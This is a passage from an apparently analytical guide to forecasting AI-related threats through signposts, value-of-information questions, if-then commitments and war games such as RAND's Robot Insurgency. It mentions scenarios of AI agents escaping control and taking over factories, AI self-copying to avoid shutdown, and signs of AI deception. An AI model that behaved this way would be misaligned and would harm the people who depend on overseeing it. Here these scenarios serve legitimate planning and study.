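Manual operation breaks even at 4 per cent. The regulator would pay for it at 8.4 per cent and should still pay at 27 per cent, but if the signpost is absent, the figure is 2.2 per cent and the regulator should keep its £40 million.

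The table compares this signpost with three others, using invented figures.

| Signpost, by 30 June | Chance of seeing it if the attack is coming | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Estimate if seen | Estimate if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers get in unnoticed | 80% | 20% | 27% | 2.2% |
| A utility abroad reports an AI-assisted break-in | 60% | 20% | 22% | 4.4% |
| AI models get better at hacking tests | 95% | 95% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
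| Police find plans for the attack | 10% | 0.5% | 65% | 7.7% |

The report from abroad is informative, since its absence would cut the estimate nearly in half, to 4.4 per cent. But that is still above the break-even probability, so the regulator should pay for manual operation whether or not the report appears.

Finding the attackers' plans would be by far the most alarming result, but not finding them would barely lower the estimate, because most plans never come to light. A scenario that has only signposts like this one can gain support but never lose much. The absence of a signpost can bring the estimate below 4 per cent only if people would expect to see that signpost if the scenario were true. If there is a 20 per cent chance of seeing it when no attack is coming, there must be at least a 64 per cent chance of seeing it before an attack.

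The regulator can also put a monetary value on a signpost. If it buys manual operation now, the expected net benefit is £44 million (£84 million minus the £40 million cost). If it waits for the test and buys manual operation only if the testers succeed, the expected net benefit rises to £57 million, before paying for the test. It could therefore spend up to £13 million on the test, provided that waiting causes no losses. It should spend nothing on investigating break-ins abroad, because the answer would not change its decision.

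These results depend on the options available. If the regulator can also buy spare equipment for £10 million, manual operation is the better choice only above 15 per cent. At 8.4 per cent it should buy the spares, and either a successful test or a report from abroad would then be a reason to switch to manual operation.

They also depend on which threats the signpost covers. The specialists gave a bribed employee a 5 per cent chance of causing the same blackout. If the regulator includes that route, the total stays above 4 per cent no matter how reassuring the evidence about AI is. The regulator would then need a signpost that covers both routes, such as how long staff take to notice any kind of intruder.

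The 80 and 20 per cent figures are also estimates and could be wrong. If the 80 per cent figure is right, a failed test brings the estimate below 4 per cent as long as the true value of the other figure is less than 56 per cent. The decision to keep the money is therefore fairly safe from errors in the 20 per cent figure.

Two signposts can be partly the same evidence. A successful break-in and a poor safety audit might both show that a utility is badly run, and an analyst who adjusts fully for each will end up too worried. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledge this weakness in their own ratings, since the judges considered each indicator separately.

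Even a good signpost will often give false alarms. At 183 of the 250 grids where the testers succeed, no attack is coming. The regulator should explain this before the test, or its staff may decide after a year without an attack that the warning was a mistake.

### Finding the most informative questions

The regulator's engineers can probably think of good signposts for a grid attack. Knowing what to watch for is much harder when the outcome is human extinction decades from now. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the Forecasting Research Institute developed for this problem.

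A *conditional tree* is a diagram that links nearer events to a distant outcome and records how much each event would change the outcome's probability. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, generalists with very good forecasting records. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then asked for events at least 10 per cent likely that would change this estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

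One question is whether AI systems will take important rights or resources from many people by 2030. The answer counts as "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, or VOI. In the formula, c is the event and U is the outcome that matters in the end:

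VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures how far a belief moves from its old value, q, to its new value, p. It is zero if the belief stays the same:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A question scores well if the answer would change someone's mind and both answers are reasonably likely, so a question about a shocking event that almost nobody expects scores badly. The researchers divide the question's score by the highest possible score, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. This gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

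They compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference.

Even so, the best of these questions would remove only about 6 per cent of a superforecaster's uncertainty. That question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffective response. The best of the popular questions, whether OpenAI would work out how to keep superintelligent AI under control, would remove less than 0.3 per cent. No single event in the next few years is likely to settle an argument about extinction.

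By the same measure, the regulator's test would remove about 22 per cent of its uncertainty about the grid attack, and the report from abroad about 10 per cent. The report from abroad would score higher than any question in the extinction study, yet it has no value for the choice between manual operation and doing nothing. VOI is a good way to find questions that change beliefs, but someone still has to check whether the change would cross a threshold for action.

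People who disagree may also need different signposts. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, from another project by the institute, found that sceptics would respond mostly to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe. Both groups were interested in whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If evaluators didn't find this, the worried group would become less worried.

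McCaslin and colleagues also devised a score for how much a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. The regulator's advisers could use it to find the test expected to bring their estimates of 10 and 40 per cent closest together.

The study has serious limits. Only eight people rated most of the questions, the probabilities were very small, and some judgements took a minute or less. The superforecasters said how they would change their minds, but they may not do so in that way when 2030 arrives. The method also takes a lot of work, and the researchers recommend using fewer questions in future.

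The institute has since opened some of the questions to the public through *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The series includes the question about extinction and four of the most informative nearer-term indicators. Visitors can forecast each indicator and say how the result would change their estimate of the chance of extinction. This could eventually give the researchers far more than eight forecasters.

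### RAND's table of indicators

In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues also start by identifying the main expert disagreements behind AI forecasts, then list what to monitor for each.

| Area | What to monitor | Dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Scores on tests that models can't pass by memorising | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
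| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering tasks that AI does, and its contribution to new ideas | Whether AI will greatly speed up AI development |
| Economic usefulness | Effects on workers' productivity, use beyond pilot projects, and national statistics | How long new abilities take to change the economy |
| Spending on computing power | The cost of training models, and whether they keep improving as it rises | Whether larger models will bring diminishing returns |
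| Sensitive capabilities | Government tests of skills in hacking, biology and autonomous operation | Whether models can move from knowledge to real operations |

The table is a good source of signposts because each row connects something observable to a dispute. But it has no dates or thresholds, so an expert could watch all five areas for years without having to admit a mistake. Elsewhere, the report comes closer to offering a signpost when it suggests that planners should reconsider their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That could become a signpost if it had a date and an agreed way to measure the share.

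Even then, the figure might not distinguish rapid acceleration from steady progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation might only keep AI research moving at its present speed. A measure of how quickly new models improve would better distinguish the two.

The report also matches different policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what models can do, even before companies sell them, while policies on jobs can respond to changes in employment and wages. The electricity regulator would therefore look mainly at the last row of the table.

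### Whether a signpost should set off a response automatically

Accurate warnings can still have no effect. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. By late October, those forces had found Chinese units in Korea. Nobody ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border, and in late November a massive Chinese offensive caught the troops unprepared.

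An *if-then commitment* is meant to prevent this kind of drift. As the AI publication Transformer explains, it requires certain protective measures to be in place if a model has a certain capability. The capability that triggers the response is called a *tripwire*. Holden Karnofsky, one of the idea's main advocates, gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposes six tripwires that may be worth preparing for.

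The response must address every important route to the harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough if someone can get hold of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. That person could undo the training. A commitment about weapons must therefore cover theft and public release as well as the model's answers.

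With if-then commitments, planners don't have to agree on when a capability will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues observe that these commitments settle who will act, and how, without a prediction of the date. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) similarly describes companies' safety policies as conditional red lines that show when stronger protection is due. A company can also avoid paying for expensive protection before a model needs it.

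Sarma and colleagues are more cautious, noting that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. In their view, officials can't easily set the right threshold in advance, people will dispute its importance when a model reaches it, and the best response will depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to guide regular assessments without committing anyone to a particular response.

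Their examples show how easily people get used to things that would once have seemed alarming. They aren't evidence that tripwires fail, because few governments had promised to do anything when a model passed an exam. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* also observes that people get used to such things, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that people writing commitments in 2020 would have included signs of deception by AI systems, that models have now shown such signs or come close, and that companies should therefore pause. But critics can object that anyone who chooses a threshold afterwards already knows the result, which is a good reason to write thresholds down now.

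Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a commitment can work when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's published policy required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. It therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards, making the weights harder to steal and adding filters against requests for help with such weapons.

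The policy led Anthropic to change what it did without waiting for proof. But Anthropic itself had written the threshold, run the assessment and chosen the safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues warn that thresholds differ a lot between developers, that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and that competition can outweigh voluntary restraint.

How automatic a response should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much the circumstances could change. The regulator has already compared its options, so it could reasonably commit to buying manual operation if the testers succeed. A government considering a halt to AI development would need to know much more, including what other countries were doing, but it could still commit to meeting within a week, with named officials and the legal powers ready. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment.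 Such triggers don't oblige officials to act, but they at least prevent them from ignoring the signpost.

### Signposts that wear out

A signpost can lose its value before its date arrives. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to be difficult when researchers introduced it in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent, and human experts about 90 per cent. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and many later models have scored similarly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often become *saturated* like this within two years of release.

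Models will pass a saturated test whether or not the attack is coming. In the earlier calculation, this makes a high score about equally likely in both cases, so the score should not change anyone's estimate.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training. Developers also have an incentive to do well on famous tests. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to a public ranking, but released a different version.

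Even the RAND table was soon out of date. It rates models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but another part of the same report gives one Google model a score of about 85 per cent in February 2026.

A scenario author can choose tests whose questions change regularly or are kept secret. The author should also compare any threshold with the current trend. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, that length would grow about elevenfold in two years. A signpost that required only a fourfold increase over the same period would probably appear in almost any future, so its absence would be more informative than its appearance.

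A test on the regulator's own control systems should stay useful longer than a general benchmark, because it measures what the regulator cares about. The test will still need to be repeated as the models and defences change.

### Threats that may give no public warning

In 1962, the Soviet Union prepared to send thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of it reached the West. American analysts knew something unusual was happening only because the force had to travel by ship. An AI company, by contrast, can make progress without moving anything that outsiders can see.

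Sarma and colleagues describe a future in which AI improves very quickly inside laboratories while the economy changes slowly. Outsiders might learn little until a company decided to release a model. The companies hold the best evidence about AI's role in AI research, such as internal records of productivity and of whether people or AI wrote the code. What they choose to publish is hard to interpret because they may benefit from exaggerating AI's contribution.

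When developers can keep a signpost event secret, not seeing it is much weaker evidence against the scenario. Suppose the regulator's signpost is a developer building a model that can break into grid control systems without human help. As before, this happens in 80 per cent of the futures that lead to the attack and 20 per cent of the others, but the developer keeps it secret three times out of four. Outsiders then see it in 20 per cent of the attack futures and 5 per cent of the rest. If they see it, the estimate still rises from 8.4 to 27 per cent. If they don't, it falls only to 7.2 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent without the secrecy.

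Better access would restore some of the lost information. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share internal measurements with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted group, and that governments test models before release. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI began to advance very rapidly. An electricity regulator can't arrange any of this by itself, but it could ask the agency that tests AI models to tell it in confidence about new hacking abilities.

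Until it has that access, the regulator should base its decision on the evidence it can get. At 7.2 per cent, manual operation is still worth buying if the alternative is to do nothing, and a few months without news from the laboratories would not be a good reason to wait.

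## Testing the scenario by playing it out

Signposts can help the regulator judge whether an attack is coming, but not how its own people would behave in a blackout. In the written scenario, the engineers wait for instructions because the author decided they would. In a war game, other people decide what the engineers do, and they may choose something the author never considered.

### How a war-game works

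RAND has run hundreds of short games about crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these games, Robot Insurgency, in enough detail for someone else to copy it.

The designer first assigns roles. Ten to sixteen players play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. The game takes two hours, and the players don't need to prepare.

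An expert then briefs them on the starting facts. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology much as they are today. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In their first *move*, the players discuss what is happening, consider options their fictional staff have prepared, and agree on what to recommend to the president. The designer then introduces an *injected event*, a new development that the players must deal with. In Robot Insurgency, a week has passed and investigators have found that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The players then make a second move.

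In many games, an *umpire* decides what each move achieves. Robot Insurgency has little need for one, because the second briefing is written in advance and the players' first decisions don't change it. When moves do have consequences, the umpire might be the facilitator or a separate team called a white cell. A white cell's independence makes its rulings easier to accept.

Finally, in the *debrief*, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the questions the players argued over and the powers, equipment and plans they wished they had. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

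### What the designer can bias

A longer game, Intelligence Rising, shows how much depends on the designer. It grew out of *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), a survey of methods by Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge. Avin found no method that reliably predicts the future of AI, but thought realistic role-play was among the most promising ways to explore it.

In the game Intelligence Rising, two teams representing governments and two representing technology companies compete to develop extremely powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between different kinds of AI. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues,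 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

The table lists the designer's main choices and how each can affect the result, with examples from the two games.

| Choice | How it can bias the game |
|---|---|
| Roles | Nobody can be surprised by an actor who isn't in the game. Intelligence Rising has teams for large technology companies but not for start-ups, which went on to build some of the best AI products. |
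| Players | People notice what they know about. In Intelligence Rising, technical players concentrated on research breakthroughs, while players from policy or business concentrated on regulation and markets. |
| Starting facts | RAND's players assume that today's politics and institutions still exist, which favours responses that rely on them. |
| Options | A list of options from fictional staff makes it less likely that players will invent their own. |
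| Injected events | If the second briefing always brings worse news, cautious first moves will tend to look inadequate. |
| Umpire | An umpire who thinks treaties rarely work may rule that the players' treaty has failed. |
| Debrief | Notetakers who look for missing capabilities will tend to find them, and may overlook what already worked. |

Casting is also difficult. Players of Intelligence Rising, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even American players found it difficult to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

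### What players lacked in RAND's games

RAND has published reports on several of its scenarios, all under the title *Infinite Potential*. The most recent, from November 2026, covers AI's effects on the economy and society and brings together 26 games held from April 2025 to May 2026 (Sytsma et al., 2026). The games used two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, and the players came from government, companies and civil society groups.

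In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that this disruption could overwhelm existing safety nets and outpace every tool the government now has. They therefore focus on what would have to be ready before a period when the economy, public trust in institutions and control over the technology might all break down.

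The scenarios were about severe economic disruption, so it isn't surprising that players expected it. Their view that current programmes would be too slow is more informative. People who work in government know roughly how long it takes to change a benefit or set up a training scheme, and they can compare that with the speed of the job losses in the scenarios. Real job losses could still be much slower.

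In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as one against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do all of these at once, so players in every run asked for a faster way to identify an attacker.

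The players also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They found these robust options without agreeing on how likely each culprit was.

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do this selectively. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that make and run them. Their discussions pointed to a need for physical off switches and manual backups. The electricity regulator might take this as support for its £40 million plan, although the players considered neither its cost nor the alternatives.

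The weight these findings deserve depends on who was playing. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third. If a former deputy secretary says that no plan exists for shutting down infected robots, that is fairly good evidence, but a junior analyst who says the same may not know about the plan.

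*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

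*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or slowing China's. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The game revealed this disagreement, but the players' recommendations still followed from what they already believed.

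### What repeated play of Intelligence Rising suggested

In Intelligence Rising, the teams usually ended up in a race. Companies told governments they cared about safety but often gave it low priority in private. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security often discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen their work. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. A side that was clearly losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

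Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Pausing development before AGI to allow time for safety checks often prevented a disaster, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such a pause may be less realistic. The facilitators came away more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and concluded that policies should work under many different courses of events.

Some of these patterns were built into the game. The designers set out to simulate a race, so we learn little from seeing one. They gave each team a score for "cyber power", which presumably encouraged players to use it. The finding about coordination is more interesting, because the rules didn't require it and the teams had reasons to avoid it. But the three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote down what they had learned. They filled in record forms for only 17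 of the 43 games, so many of their conclusions rest on memory. They acknowledge these problems and want other teams to build and run similar games.

### Role-playing as a way to predict decisions

If players behave as the real parties would, a game might also predict what those parties will decide. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this on actual conflicts. Some participants played the opposing parties and negotiated, and Green treated their decision as a forecast. Others read about the same conflict and predicted the decision without acting it out.

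*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared these methods with the predictions of 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Over six conflicts, the role-players did best, followed by the game theorists and then people using unaided judgement. A natural objection was that the six conflicts didn't suit game theory, so Green's second study, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists prefer. The combined results leave out one of the original six conflicts. Across the remaining eight, 62 per cent of the role-players' forecasts were correct, compared with 31 per cent of the game theorists' and 32 per cent of those made by students using unaided judgement.

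The role-players were students too, so they didn't succeed because they knew more. Experts on conflict who relied on unaided judgement did no better than chance. They beat chance when they used a structured procedure for comparing the case with similar past conflicts, but the role-players were still more accurate. Role-playing probably works better because it's hard to work out in one's head how two sides will react to each other over several rounds, while each role-player only has to respond to what the other side has just done.

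In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) examined the first study for bias and found that its design had favoured the game theorists, so role-playing's real advantage was probably larger than the 44 per cent reduction in errors that Green reported. Armstrong had long promoted role-playing as a forecasting method, so sceptical readers might want an independent assessment.

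Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the method may do worse on others. Role-players were also wrong more than a third of the time, so the outcome of a single game is a weak prediction. The conflicts were between people, whose interests the researchers could describe in a page or two, but nobody can write a reliable role for an AI agent with unknown aims. When AI agents appeared in Robot Insurgency, the players had to guess the agents' aims and asked for a better understanding of how such a system might think.

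The regulator could use this method to study whether one utility would lend its engineers to another when both fear a blackout. The method suits this question because the two sides are known, their interests conflict, and the decision affects how quickly power returns. The regulator could have several pairs of people play the two utilities and see how often they agree to share engineers.

### What a game can and cannot establish

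A game is good at revealing gaps because people can check afterward whether a gap is real. If two agencies both claim the power to order a shutdown, or neither does, a lawyer can confirm it the next day. If two plans rely on the same helicopters, someone can count the helicopters. One game is enough to find such a problem, even if the game's story is unlikely.

Dark Winter, an American exercise held in June 2001, simulated a smallpox attack. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it exposed a shortage of spare hospital capacity, conflicts between state and federal policies, and policymakers' poor understanding of biological attacks. It also suggested that officials should see the public as potential helpers in the response, not only as victims. Most of these findings would also matter in a natural epidemic, so their value did not depend on terrorists obtaining smallpox.

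Games can also bring up options that nobody had considered, which is one reason authors use them when writing scenarios, as the AI Futures Project did with AI 2027. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players tended to be more creative when they met in person, often because teammates argued. But a capability that players want in one game may be useless in another scenario. Capability-based planning addresses this by comparing needs across many scenarios.

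A game cannot establish how probable its scenario is. The attack happens in every run of Robot Insurgency because the designer put it there. Even events that the players bring about show only how often people like them do such things under those rules, and most series of games are too short to measure even that. An event with a 50 per cent chance of occurring in each game has about a 6 per cent chance of never occurring in four games (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). An event with a 10 per cent chance in each game is about as likely to never occur in 26 games (0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06). So an event's absence from a series of games is not a good reason to stop planning for it.

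Rich Girven of RAND compares the games to the feedback that keeps a machine under control, and hopes they can help society keep control of AI. The games give feedback on plans, since players find out that a plan is missing, but not on the threat itself, because everything players learn about the AI system comes from the person who wrote the briefing.

### When players take the premise as fact

People who spend two hours dealing with an imaginary crisis may leave thinking it more likely. Montgomery and Nelson warn that exploring a scenario can make its outcome seem more probable than outcomes nobody explored, and that planners who have only one scenario tend to anchor on it. Players are probably more susceptible than readers because they have spent an hour arguing about what to do.

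The designers of Intelligence Rising saw this happen and partly intended it. They made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. They report that large changes in players' beliefs are possible, and that playing made radical change through AI seem normal to discuss. Real progress was later closer to the game's pace than to the designers' forecasts. Players who came to expect faster progress were lucky, because the game would have been just as persuasive if progress had stalled.

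*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately playing out how the public and politicians might revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They also assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and try to shut down AI quickly, but would struggle because Congress might not understand the technology, the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure, and people could already download many models.

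OpenAI told Curi that it works through a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. But many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

Companies have good reason to rehearse for a disaster that their products might cause, and they have done so with officials before. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) describes the first joint simulation of a cyberattack on an important AI system, held in June 2024 by federal agencies, AI companies and security firms. Participants concluded that such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack. But the 2026 planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives hope to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. The assumption that Congress wouldn't know how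 to respond suits companies that want to advise it. A former senator playing the part of Congress might show them one that acts faster and asks for less advice than they expect. Curi doesn't report whether anyone has that role.

The simplest remedy is to change the premise and play again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an established type of game, the alternative conditions game, in which designers compare the decisions people make under different circumstances. If players choose the same measures when the AI is much weaker, or when the disaster has an ordinary cause, the case for those measures doesn't depend on the original premise. RAND's repeated runs mostly varied the players and kept the scenario nearly the same, so they are better evidence of whether different groups agree than of whether the premise matters. The first turn of Robot Insurgency is a partial exception, since players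 had to consider several possible culprits.

A workshop can do something similar without a full game. In July 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They worked through two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. They found some, such as using taxes and public purchasing to share the wealth from AI, even though they still disagreed about how likely each future was.

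Another remedy is a control group. The organiser randomly assigns people either to play the game or to spend the same two hours discussing the same briefing without roles or injected events. Everyone writes down their recommendations and their estimate of the threat's probability before and after. If the two groups recommend the same things, the game has added little. If only the players' estimates have risen, and none of them can name a new route to the harm, the organiser should suspect that the experience of playing raised them. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Gruetzemacher and colleagues report such a comparison, so it's hard to tell how much their players learned from the game and how much from the discussion.

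### A two-hour game of the grid attack

The regulator could use RAND's format with 12 players: two of its own officials, two control-room managers from each of three regions, and one person each from the energy ministry, the national cybersecurity agency, the company that stores spare equipment, and the contractor that supplies extra engineers. An engineer from a foreign grid could be the umpire because they would have no stake in the budget.

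| Minutes | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Players learn that the control computers in two regions have stopped responding. Nobody knows why. | Whether managers tell one another, and how, if the usual network is down |
| 15–50 | First move | Who has the authority to disconnect a region or order manual operation |
| 50–60 | The third region loses control, and all three ask the contractor for engineers. | Whether the regions' plans depend on the same people |
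| 60–95 | Second move. The computers come back, but they may still be compromised. | Who decides that it is safe to use them, and who gets the engineers |
| 95–120 | Debrief | What the regulator could buy or agree before it settles the budget |

The game would mostly test the last two steps of the scenario. If the managers of the third region disconnect it in the first move, before the attack can spread, step four is less likely than the author assumed, at least with those managers in charge. If nobody will trust the computers again, step five could last longer than the scenario allows.

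Suppose the players discover that all three regions have been counting on the same 60 engineers. The regulator's staff can check the contracts the next morning and might then estimate that manual operation would prevent a quarter of the £2 billion loss instead of half. The break-even probability for manual operation would rise from 4 to 8 per cent, just below the 8.4 per cent estimate for the attack. The spare equipment was already the better buy at 8.4 per cent. It would now be better at any probability, because it costs a quarter as much as manual operation and should prevent £800 million of the loss instead of £500 million. The regulator could buy the spares, or find out what training more engineers would cost. It would need a timed drill before relying on the new estimate for manual operation, because a game can't measure how much of the loss the existing staff would prevent.

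The regulator should also run the game a second time with different players and a faulty software update as the cause. The shortage of engineers would matter just as much, but the players might decide whether to trust the computers in five minutes instead of half an hour. In both versions, the players would write down the chance of an AI-assisted attack before the briefing and after the debrief. The regulator should leave its own estimate at 8.4 per cent, even if the players are shaken, unless one of them has thought of a route to the blackout that the specialists missed.

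## Deciding how vivid the scenario should be

Two hours of role-play can shake people without teaching them anything new about how likely a blackout is. A written scenario can do the same, and its author has some control over how strongly. The regulator's scenario could describe "a loss of supply across three regions", or it could follow a nurse through a hospital as its batteries run down. Officials will probably remember the nurse. But they may also come to think the attack more likely, or want to spend more on preparing for it, just because they can picture it.

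### What imagining an event does to judgement

In 1982 the psychologists Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published experiments with 206 students and 79 homeowners. According to a summary in *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), students who imagined committing a crime or winning a prize later thought such an event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers described the advantages of cable television to one group of homeowners and asked the other to imagine enjoying them. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second. Imagination affected what people did as well as what they expected, although subscribing to cable is a small and pleasant decision.

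Imagining something can make it seem more or less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that the effect depended on how easily people could picture the symptoms, and that trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture made the disease seem less likely. An author who asks readers to picture something very strange, such as the thoughts of a superintelligence, may therefore make them more sceptical.

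Szpunar and Schacter tested whether imagining an event repeatedly changes how plausible it seems. They asked 30 students to list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random and had the students imagine an event involving each combination. On the final day, the students imagined some events once and others four times, then rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

| Kind of event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
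|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 (not a significant change) |

The students had received no new evidence about these events. At first they thought the emotional events less plausible than the neutral ones, but repetition removed that difference. A later brain-imaging experiment, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found higher plausibility ratings for events people had imagined often (2.93 versus 2.60). However, these were private encounters with people the students knew, and plausibility ratings aren't probability estimates.

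Other experiments found no effect. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), some of the 187 students studied repeatedly imagined achieving their own goals, but this didn't make them think success was more likely. In a 2020 experiment on climate risk, Norwegian psychologists asked 85 students to imagine themselves in specific situations, such as driving on a flooded road, and another 85 to think about floods and extreme temperatures in general terms. The two groups gave similar ratings of the risk to themselves and to people in Norway.

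The climate experiment was a fairly weak test. Students in the general group reported thoughts almost as vivid as those in the other group, averaging 5.17 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale. They also rated how risky more floods would be if they came, which is closer to severity than likelihood. Familiarity might also explain both null results. People have usually thought about their own goals and about climate change before, whereas the events in Szpunar and Schacter's study were new to the students. If so, officials reading about an unfamiliar AI threat are among the readers whose estimates a vivid story could change most.

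A second scenario can also change how people read the first. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand and a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case had come true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts. Seeing it should have made no difference, because describing the best case doesn't change what would happen in the worst.

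### How readers respond to stories about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested news headlines rather than full scenarios. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

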